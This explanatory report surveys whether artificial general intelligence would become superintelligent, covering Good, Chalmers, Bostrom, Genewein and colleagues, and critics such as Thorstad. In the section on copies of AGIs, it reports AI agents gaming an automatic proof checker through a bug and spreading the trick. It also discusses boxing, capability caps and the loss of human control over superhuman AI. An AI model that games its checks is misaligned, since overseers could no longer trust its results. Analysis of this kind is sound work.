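# Whether artificial general intelligence would become superintelligent, and whether limits or different designs could prevent it

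## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at almost all of them. Many researchers and philosophers hold that once developers build AGI, superintelligence will very likely follow, and that only deliberate limits on AI systems or a different way of building them could prevent it. Others expect progress to slow or stop near human level. The dispute goes back to the 1960s, and for most of that time nobody knew how to build such machines. Today many of the largest AI companies aim to build AGI in the coming decade, and some people in the industry say it already exists.

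### AGI and superintelligence

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could work almost anywhere that human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Neither man specified how capable a system must be to count as AGI, and others have since set their own thresholds.

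A second DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives usable definitions of AGI and superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as performing at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because they could otherwise build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and no machine could ever beat them. A system that only matched good human experts across the board would fall somewhere between the two levels.

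Other authors set the threshold for superintelligence differently. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers requires a machine to be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Some writers require only that it clearly outperform the best individual humans.

These choices change the answer to the main question. If the bar for AGI is low, it may already exist. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by Musser, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who holds that AGI arrived with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were barely articulate but general. If he is right, the passage from AGI to superintelligence has been under way for several years and is not finished, which is evidence against a sudden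 jump but little evidence against an eventual one.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a high bar for AGI, an "Einstein test" in which an AI is given only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and must work out, unprompted, what Einstein published in 1905. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports from an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. Almost no human could pass the Einstein test. A machine that did would already have come much of the way to superintelligence when it first counted as AGI, so the claim that AGI leads to superintelligence would be close to true by definition. The claim is most substantive when the bar is the ability of a typical person, because a machine that met it would still have to improve considerably to become superintelligent.

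*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard between these by requiring an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes a standard psychological model of human abilities, divides it into ten components worth 10% each, and adapts the tests psychologists give to people. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

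That model is now old, but newer models are still uneven. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. The two percentages are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap, but few people would find the mathematics easier than the computer tasks.

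The phrase "human-level AI" tends to mislead because AI systems' abilities are uneven. A system becomes an AGI only when its weakest important abilities reach the level of a typical person, and by then others will be far above it. Today's language models, for example, can already take in several books in seconds. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, and there may never be a time when a machine is about as clever as a person in every respect. A very uneven system might also surpass people at a particular kind of work, such as AI research, before it qualified as an AGI.

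Methods for measuring such a profile are still incomplete. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, using tasks the systems have never seen, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report a percentile for each faculty rather than a single score. Good tests exist for some faculties, but there are large gaps for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (knowing what one knows).

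### Whether AGI is already here

*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, an AI system can rewrite a half-million-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, and that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have together proved the Riemann hypothesis. Several respected people say this generation of systems is AGI, but others of equal standing, including Hassabis, say it is not.

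The boldest statements came from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both in September 2026. Both men have products to sell, and AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, took the same view in November, according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

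Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. The four academics argue that it does, because nobody expects a person to be perfect or to master every subject before granting that they have general intelligence, and AI deserves the same treatment. Eddy Keming Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

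In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin revived an old objection that right answers alone don't prove intelligence, because a big enough look-up table could give them all without being intelligent. The objection matters less for this report's question than in the philosophy of mind. Chalmers sets it aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, arguing that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it "really" understood anything.

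### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument that machines would not stop at the human level usually starts from a few sentences by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

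Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it.

Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than the best engineers at designing machines, so his reasoning does not start from AGI. A machine with only the abilities of a typical person could not design computers, because a typical person cannot. Good addressed the step from AGI to ultraintelligence in a less famous passage, a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment, but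 wrote that if engineers could build one, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

Good gave no argument for the doubling. It is a guess about how much extra ability extra spending buys, and much of the present dispute is still about that guess. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. That error is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates, but it does not affect the rest of his reasoning.

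### The argument in seven steps

Put together from several authors, the modern claim runs roughly as follows. The wording and the numbering are a reconstruction.

1. Developers build an AGI.
2. Human ability is not a ceiling. Much more capable minds are possible.
3. At least one practical route leads from AGI to such a mind.
4. Developers will take that route unless something stops them.
5. So superintelligence very likely follows AGI.
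6. Stopping it requires people either to bound AI systems or to design them differently.
7. Those limits must hold for every developer able to build a superintelligence, which is hard to achieve.

The first five steps are the argument that the transition will happen, and Chalmers's more formal version makes roughly the same argument. The last two are the argument that it is hard to prevent, and a reader can accept the first argument without the second. The "very likely" in step 5 requires high confidence in the earlier steps. Suppose an AGI exists, and someone gives steps 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 90% each, assuming in each case that the earlier steps hold. The conclusion then has a probability of about 73%. For step 5 to reach 90%, each of the three would need a probability of nearly 97%.

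Step 2 is the least technical. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to adopt the term AGI, says in Musser's article that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

Genewein and colleagues list four routes for step 3: more computing power and data for current kinds of systems, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of AGIs working together, and AI that improves AI. Developers could pursue all four at once.

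The first two routes are easier to explain in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the calculation increases effective compute as much as tripling the number of machines. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that pace would mean ten billion times today's effective compute. But if each equal gain in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth each year produces only steady progress in ability.

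The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. The term covers partial help as well as full automation, and a mild form is probably already under way, since current models produce and select training data for their successors. "Intelligence explosion" now means recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI progress accelerate sharply. This is one way step 3 could be true, but the other three routes would remain if it never happened.

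The "unless" in step 4 covers what Chalmers calls defeaters. A defeater is anything that would keep people or machines from using their capacity to build intelligent systems, and he mentions disasters, lack of desire and active prevention. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a lasting decision not to proceed.

Steps 6 and 7 concern deliberate prevention. Bounding a system means limiting it in one of two ways. Confinement, or boxing, cuts it off from the outside world except through narrow channels that people monitor. A capability cap limits how capable the system is allowed to be, or how much computing power its developers may use to train or run it.

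Proposals for a different design mostly depend on whether the AI is an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps. The alternative is tool AI, which answers questions or performs set tasks on request and has no goals of its own. Whether an AGI could be a tool depends partly on how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the well-educated-adult standard leaves out autonomous agency. Chen and colleagues likewise compare present language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, objected that, on a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. If that view is correct, no AGI can be purely a tool, and one of the main proposals for preventing superintelligence fails.

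Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, intend. Alignment alone does not prevent superintelligence, because a perfectly aligned AGI would help its makers build a superintelligence if they wanted one.

### Whether, how fast and how dangerous

People who argue about this subject often confuse whether AGI leads to superintelligence with how long that would take. Genewein and colleagues leave open anything from months to decades. If the transition took fifty years of ordinary engineering, the seven-step argument's conclusion would still be true without any explosion, so evidence against an explosion is not necessarily evidence against superintelligence. Speed can still affect whether superintelligence arrives, because a slow transition leaves more time for defeaters, including a political decision to stop.

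The third question is whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and people who agree on the first question can disagree completely on this one. Good opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion could bring cures for all known diseases or the end of the human race. Such views affect whether anyone will try to prevent the machine from being built, though not whether it can be built. Governments and companies are unlikely to accept the burdens of step 6 unless they fear superintelligence.

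## The case that AGI leads on to superintelligence

Good only guessed how an AGI would become a better designer of machines than the best engineers. Chalmers treats that step separately in his 2010 argument, which is still useful because it states each premise clearly enough for an opponent to choose which to reject.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly an AGI. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence by his human-and-mouse standard. The argument runs:

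1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each line assumes that no defeater intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much weaker than the popular picture of a machine that becomes superintelligent within days.

Chalmers calls line 1 the equivalence premise. It matters least here because superintelligence only becomes a pressing question once an AGI exists. He supports the premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should manage it faster. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he gave this evolutionary argument a secondary role,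 partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if it was an extraordinary fluke. They can therefore infer little from this about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

The extension premise is the step from AI to AI+. It depends on building AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, since Chalmers points out that doing it better wouldn't necessarily produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because making an already accurate simulation more accurate won't make it more intelligent. But almost every program has had room for improvement, and developers who reached AI through machine learning could improve the learning algorithm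 or run it for longer.

Events since 2010 have strengthened this premise. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and developers have extended the method repeatedly, far enough that AI now helps to prove famous theorems. An opponent can still argue that the method will stop working near the human level, either because people are about as intelligent as anything can be or because human-level systems are the best that people can build. Chalmers accepts that both are possible but finds neither plausible, since either limit would have to fall at the human level by coincidence.

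### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise, which takes AI+ to AI++, spells out the steps in Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its makers' intelligence by some amount, which Chalmers labels δ (delta). Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a better system than they could. If each new system exceeds the one before it by at least δ, enough generations will produce superintelligence.

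The argument works only if more intelligent machines are better at making intelligent machines by a large enough margin. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

How intelligent the machines become depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. Machines that start at human level would then reach superintelligence in 49 generations. If each gain is instead half the previous one, so that 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%, they never get more than about 21% above human level, however many generations they build. The first generation gains 10% in both cases, so its gain can't show which case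 applies.

The thesis only has to hold for the 49 or so generations needed to reach superintelligence, and for at least one type of system that people can build. As evidence that it might, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average human. He suggests that the difference in their design ability is fairly small on the scale of possible minds, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. This is only suggestive, because Turing also had an unusual education and able colleagues, and a large effect from one person's talent doesn't establish that the next gain will be equally large.

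An audience member in Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that shows the weakness. A superteacher is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers's diagnosis is that a teacher who is 10% better may not turn out pupils who teach 10% better, and that the human brain limits how far the process can go. A defender of Good has to argue that designing machines is different. There is a reasonable case for that, since a designer can change a machine's "brain" while a teacher has to work with the pupil's, but this removes only the second problem.

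The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because each machine must beat its maker by at least a fixed margin, δ. This answers the formal objection but, as Chalmers acknowledges, leaves open whether real machines can keep improving by that much. He wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his argument may depend largely on it.

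The argument also has a measurement problem. "10% more intelligent" means little without a scale, and Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He avoids the problem by replacing general intelligence with an ability that helps to create more of itself and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. He suggests programming for the first. A machine that programs better than people can write a machine that programs better still, and if programming skill goes along with skill at other kinds of reasoning, those will improve too. This version is closer to the current debate, which is largely about whether AI can do AI research and much less about IQ.

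### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers sums up his view as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and each part can fail. Structural obstacles would prevent self-amplification. There may be no higher levels of intelligence to reach, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish, for example if each gain in intelligence is half the size of the last. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of these obstacles. Correlation obstacles would mean that machines keep getting better at programming but not at science, diplomacy or anything else of interest.

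Only failures of manifestation, in which the capacity exists but goes unused, count as defeaters. If "defeater" covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the argument would establish only the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

Some defeaters are situational, such as disasters and resource shortages. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stall because they run out of energy or another resource, though he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Other defeaters are motivational, and these can arise in machines as well as people. The machines might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they see that a more intelligent successor would not be in their interest.

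Chalmers thinks the motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop the process. He accepts that one AI+ with a strong wish to create greater AI+ would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance, but only if that machine comes first. If other AI+ machines already exist, they may be able to control it.

### Bostrom's formula

Chalmers's argument has no clock in it beyond "within decades". Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, tried to supply one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a formula that *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives as:

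Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve; when it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain. The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on Bostrom's claims about the two quantities.

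At first, people supply the effort to improve the system. As the system improves, it contributes more, until it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which most of the improvement comes from its own work. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* models the simplest case, in which recalcitrance stays constant. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every year if a team of fixed size supplies the effort, but grows exponentially if the system supplies it, because the effort grows along with the intelligence.

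Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system starts with an intelligence of 10 units, recalcitrance is also 10, and a human team supplies 10 units of effort. The system then gains one unit a year and reaches 60 after 50 years. If the system instead supplies effort equal to its own intelligence, it starts at the same pace but reaches nearly 1,500 in the same time. But recalcitrance might rise in proportion to intelligence. The two would then cancel out, and the system would again gain a fixed amount each year, even though it supplies all the effort.

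Bostrom thought that making a system more intelligent was more likely to become easier than harder around the human level. A single insight might be all that was missing to make the rest of a system work. A system that had just learned to read properly could absorb the internet, and a project could multiply its hardware by buying more. Meanwhile, success would attract money and talent. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not exclude decades or centuries.

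*Superintelligence 6* sets out the reasoning in ten steps, though its author does not think it holds. One objection in the discussion below it is that by the time an AI reaches the human level, its developers will already have used whatever easy gains they could find. This is roughly what happened. Language models were trained on much of the internet and ran on enormous numbers of chips long before anyone called them AGI, so those particular gains will no longer be available when AI reaches that level.

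The guide also illustrates how far away crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A product can feed back into its own development for years without anyone noticing. The feedback becomes strong only when the product does a large share of the work of improving itself, which for AI means a large share of AI research.

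More effort may not bring faster progress, either. In the guide's comparison of government funding for renewable energy with measures of technical progress, a steep rise in funding in the early 1980s had surprisingly little visible effect. This is one quick comparison from a different field, but Bostrom's chapter has no figures to counter it, so his argument about speed remains only plausible.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

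The most prominent recent book on this side is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. According to the book's description, the companies now trying to build superintelligence have "a good chance" of succeeding within years or decades. The book's central claim, according to *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025), is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. That claim is about danger, and the "if" in the title leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI.

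"Years or decades" is also a more cautious forecast than one Yudkowsky made in a 1996 essay. Computing speed was doubling every two years, so he reasoned that human-level AIs doing the work would take two years to double it again. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. He expected the singularity by 2021, and has since marked the essay obsolete. The sum is correct, but it assumes that only thinking takes time when making a better chip. Factories and experiments also take time, and they don't speed up just because the engineers think faster.

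### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues make a broader case, which relies less on machines redesigning themselves. They start with how software differs from a brain.

An AI can take in and produce information much faster than a person, and more computing power can make it think faster or consider more possibilities at once. It can have a far larger working memory. It can move to a better computer, which no brain can do. Developers can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause the copies, restore them from a backup or start more when there is more work.

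The copies can also share experience by exchanging records of what they have seen and done, or even by combining the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, so that a lesson one learns during the day reaches all of them by evening. A developer could train one instance as a specialist and then run ten thousand copies of it. A surgeon who learns a new technique, by contrast, has to teach it to others, who each need months of practice.

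All of these advantages grow as computers improve. Faster computers help people too, but they don't make people think faster. Machines may also have disadvantages. The brain's analogue computing may use energy more efficiently, and the researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep concepts because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can transmit everything might never need to form them. Even so, Genewein and colleagues judge it "unlikely that artificial intelligence would plateau at or near human intelligence", at least when counting groups of AIs as well as individual ones.

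Falling costs are important to this argument. Better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to four. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, about $15,000 in eight, and just under $1,000 in ten.

That estimate holds even if spending on AI does not rise. Prices have fallen faster than it assumes, by a factor of between five and thirteen a year since 2023 depending on the measure, although competition between companies accounts for some of the drop. Ten years is a long time for any such trend to last. The calculation also shows only that existing abilities become cheap, not whether new ones will appear, and the most capable new models may need much more computing than the old ones.

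### A million copies

Falling costs might be enough to produce superintelligence, even if AI never became more intelligent than the first AGI. If that AGI costs $1 billion a year to run and costs fall fourfold a year, the same $1 billion will run about a million copies ten years later. Larger budgets would make a million copies possible sooner. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the number of AIs could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become a million in a little over two years.

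Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at about what thirty thousand experts could do in ten years, which is 300,000 years of work. A million copies of an AGI working at human speed would do that much work in under four months, and they wouldn't need to sleep. No single copy would be superintelligent, but the group might meet the definition, just as a company can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone.

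Chalmers reached a similar conclusion with an argument about speed. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Even if human minds are close to the best possible design, he would place this being at least as far above people as people are above dogs, if not as far as they are above mice.

It is easier to calculate how many copies of an AGI could run than to show that together they would amount to a superintelligence. An AGI need only match a person of ordinary ability, and a million copies of such a person would not have discovered general relativity. The argument is much stronger if the system being copied is already an expert at the relevant work. This may well be true, since the first AGI will probably be superhuman at many things, but it is an extra assumption.

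Adding more AIs also helps only when the work can be divided among them. A search through ten million candidate drugs can be split among a million workers, but a proof in which every step depends on the one before can't be, and a ten-year clinical trial takes ten years however many AIs there are. Genewein and colleagues leave open what kinds of tasks a group of AIs can handle, and whether identical copies can gain much from working together. Human organisations benefit from having people who know different things, whereas today's groups of AIs gain mostly from working in parallel. Their specialisation is often superficial, and sometimes consists only of different instructions for each copy.

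On the other hand, AI groups would avoid some of the problems that make large human organisations slow. A company needs layers of managers because a chief executive can't talk to 100,000 employees, whereas an AI chief executive more or less could. But fast communication spreads mistakes as readily as discoveries. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on unsolved problems. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

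Still, the argument from copies is probably the hardest part of the case to dismiss, because it doesn't require anyone to invent a mind better than a human one. It also bears on the common expectation that progress will slow because research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. If AI systems could do the research, a developer could have 18 times as many researchers within weeks by installing more computers, or within hours by taking machines off other work, although these AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

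### Four routes, and how independent they are

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. One is copies of an AGI working together, and another is continued scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling has the best record of the four, because AI performance has improved with scale along fairly regular curves, which forecasters can extend. But a curve for test scores doesn't show which new abilities the next increase will bring, or when the returns will shrink. Extra computing power is also nearly useless if the method is bad. Chess programs beat people by searching cleverly, and a program that tried every possible sequence of moves would run out of time on any computer.

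New methods might therefore be necessary. Developers now train a model on human-made data, adjust it and then freeze its internal settings. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this approach won't reach even AGI without additions such as the ability to keep learning while in use. Many researchers are working on those additions. A more radical change, to a different kind of hardware or a wholly new way of training, could bring large gains, but nobody can forecast such a discovery from past data.

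Recursive self-improvement is the remaining route, and it can take several forms. In the form that Good had in mind, AI designs better AI, including the code and the chips. AI can also improve by producing better material to learn from. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used its current judgement to search for good moves, trained on what the search found, and searched again with better judgement. It went from beginner to far beyond any human player without any change to its basic design. However, board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and most of what people want from a superintelligence has neither. A third form is division of labour, as when efficient farming frees someone like Einstein to do physics. It is unclear how much AIs would gain from this.

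Self-improvement gets the most attention, and critics often treat it as the whole case. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the claim that AI systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement. If Thorstad is right, Good's intelligence explosion won't happen and Chalmers's amplification premise loses its main support. The other routes could still lead to superintelligence at a steadier pace.

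Each additional route to superintelligence makes it more likely, because only one has to succeed. If there were four independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%. Progress on one route can also help another. For example, a large group of AI researchers might find a new method that makes scaling more productive.

But the four routes are not independent. Scaling, large groups of copies and AI-run research all need huge amounts of computing power, so a lasting shortage of chips, electricity or money would hurt all three at once. If the same few conditions determined whether each route worked, the chance that at least one worked would be nearer 40% than 87%. A political decision to stop could close all four, including the search for new methods. Physics and logic set limits as well, though Genewein and colleagues see no sign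 that these lie near the human level. Someone who expects AI to stall at AGI therefore has to show that all four routes would be blocked.

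## The case that AGI may stop short of superintelligence

Most doubters question how quickly AI could surpass human intelligence, and few argue that it never could. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), for example, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives several reasons to think a runaway intelligence explosion is improbable, but he also writes, "I am not predicting that AI will fail to achieve super-human intelligence."

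Some people predict that machines will never go far beyond human ability, which is a much stronger claim than Walsh's. Others think "superintelligence" is too confused an idea to support a prediction either way. An argument for one of these views often does not support the others.

### Arguments that machines cannot surpass people

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician, answered Chalmers's paper with an argument from the theory of computation. Ordinary computers can only compute what a Turing machine can, and a Turing machine can't create a system of a more powerful computational class. Bringsjord concluded that ordinary AI could never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that greater intelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. If human brains compute only what Turing machines can, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein had the greatest intelligence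 possible within it.

The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that nobody could design a mind greater than a human one without completely understanding human psychology. Machine learning has largely undermined this objection, since developers don't know in detail how their best systems work, yet those systems outperform people at many tasks.

Other critics held that human intelligence depends on having a body or belonging to a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give an AI a body and the company of other intelligent systems. Even if they couldn't, the objection would mainly be a reason to doubt that AGI can be built, since an AGI that already exists must have whatever ordinary human ability requires.

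Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible. But even Drew McDermott, one of his firmest critics, thought it would be surprising if no mind could have more intelligence than the minimum needed for civilisation. Critics with more serious objections accept that greater minds are possible but dispute how quickly anyone could build them.

### Thorstad and the growth assumptions

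In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that a long period of accelerating growth would follow and leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called the assumptions behind this prediction "implausible" in his 2022 draft and "undersupported" in the published version. There he argues that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect such growth, and that people should think it unlikely until somebody does.

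In most accounts of how AGI would become superintelligent, intelligence would have to grow extraordinarily fast. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, which is still too slow for most of these accounts. Bostrom's model uses hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising until the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

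Growth of this kind has occurred before, but it didn't last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. As of late 2026, it is about eight billion.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion begin. Sixty years after Good's paper, no system had kept improving itself without human direction. In experiments, self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers had thought of every major new design. The lack of an explosion in those sixty years is weak evidence, since for most of them no machine could do research at all. El Louadi also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion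 to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were already at around 90%, so the gains had to shrink regardless of how the models' abilities were changing.

One reply to Thorstad is to defend a less extreme version of the hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak one is much easier to support and nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety within a short time. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using evidence about how quickly machine learning has progressed. However, steady growth could also lead to superintelligence.

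### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where each catch takes longer because the remaining fish are deeper and warier. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research yielded over forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

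Computer chips are the closest example to AI. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip continued to double about every two years (Moore's law) only because companies kept adding researchers and money. It doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before.

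Thorstad accepts that AI would be better than people at mastering a huge body of existing knowledge, which is one of the things that slow human research. But he argues that even more intelligent researchers would find new discoveries increasingly hard to make, because the easy ones get used up no matter who makes them.

But a developer could multiply AI researchers 18-fold in weeks. If 18 times as many researchers did 18 times as much work, and chip research kept getting harder at the old rate, the next doubling would take about six weeks. Progress would then slow, as Thorstad predicts, but it would return to the old pace of one doubling every two years only after about 21 more doublings. Those doublings would amount to a three-million-fold improvement and would take about 14 years instead of 43.

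Physical limits would stop transistors from shrinking long before then, and a chip factory takes more than six weeks to build, so the argument has moved to software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. It also finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, the gains from AI improving AI could outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed, though some of it suggests returns high enough for runaway growth from software alone.

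The history of algorithms also gives the doubters some support. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that nearly half of the families had barely become more efficient on very large problems in several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Language models have been in the fastest group, with training efficiency doubling about every eight months, but how long they will stay there can't be inferred from their record.

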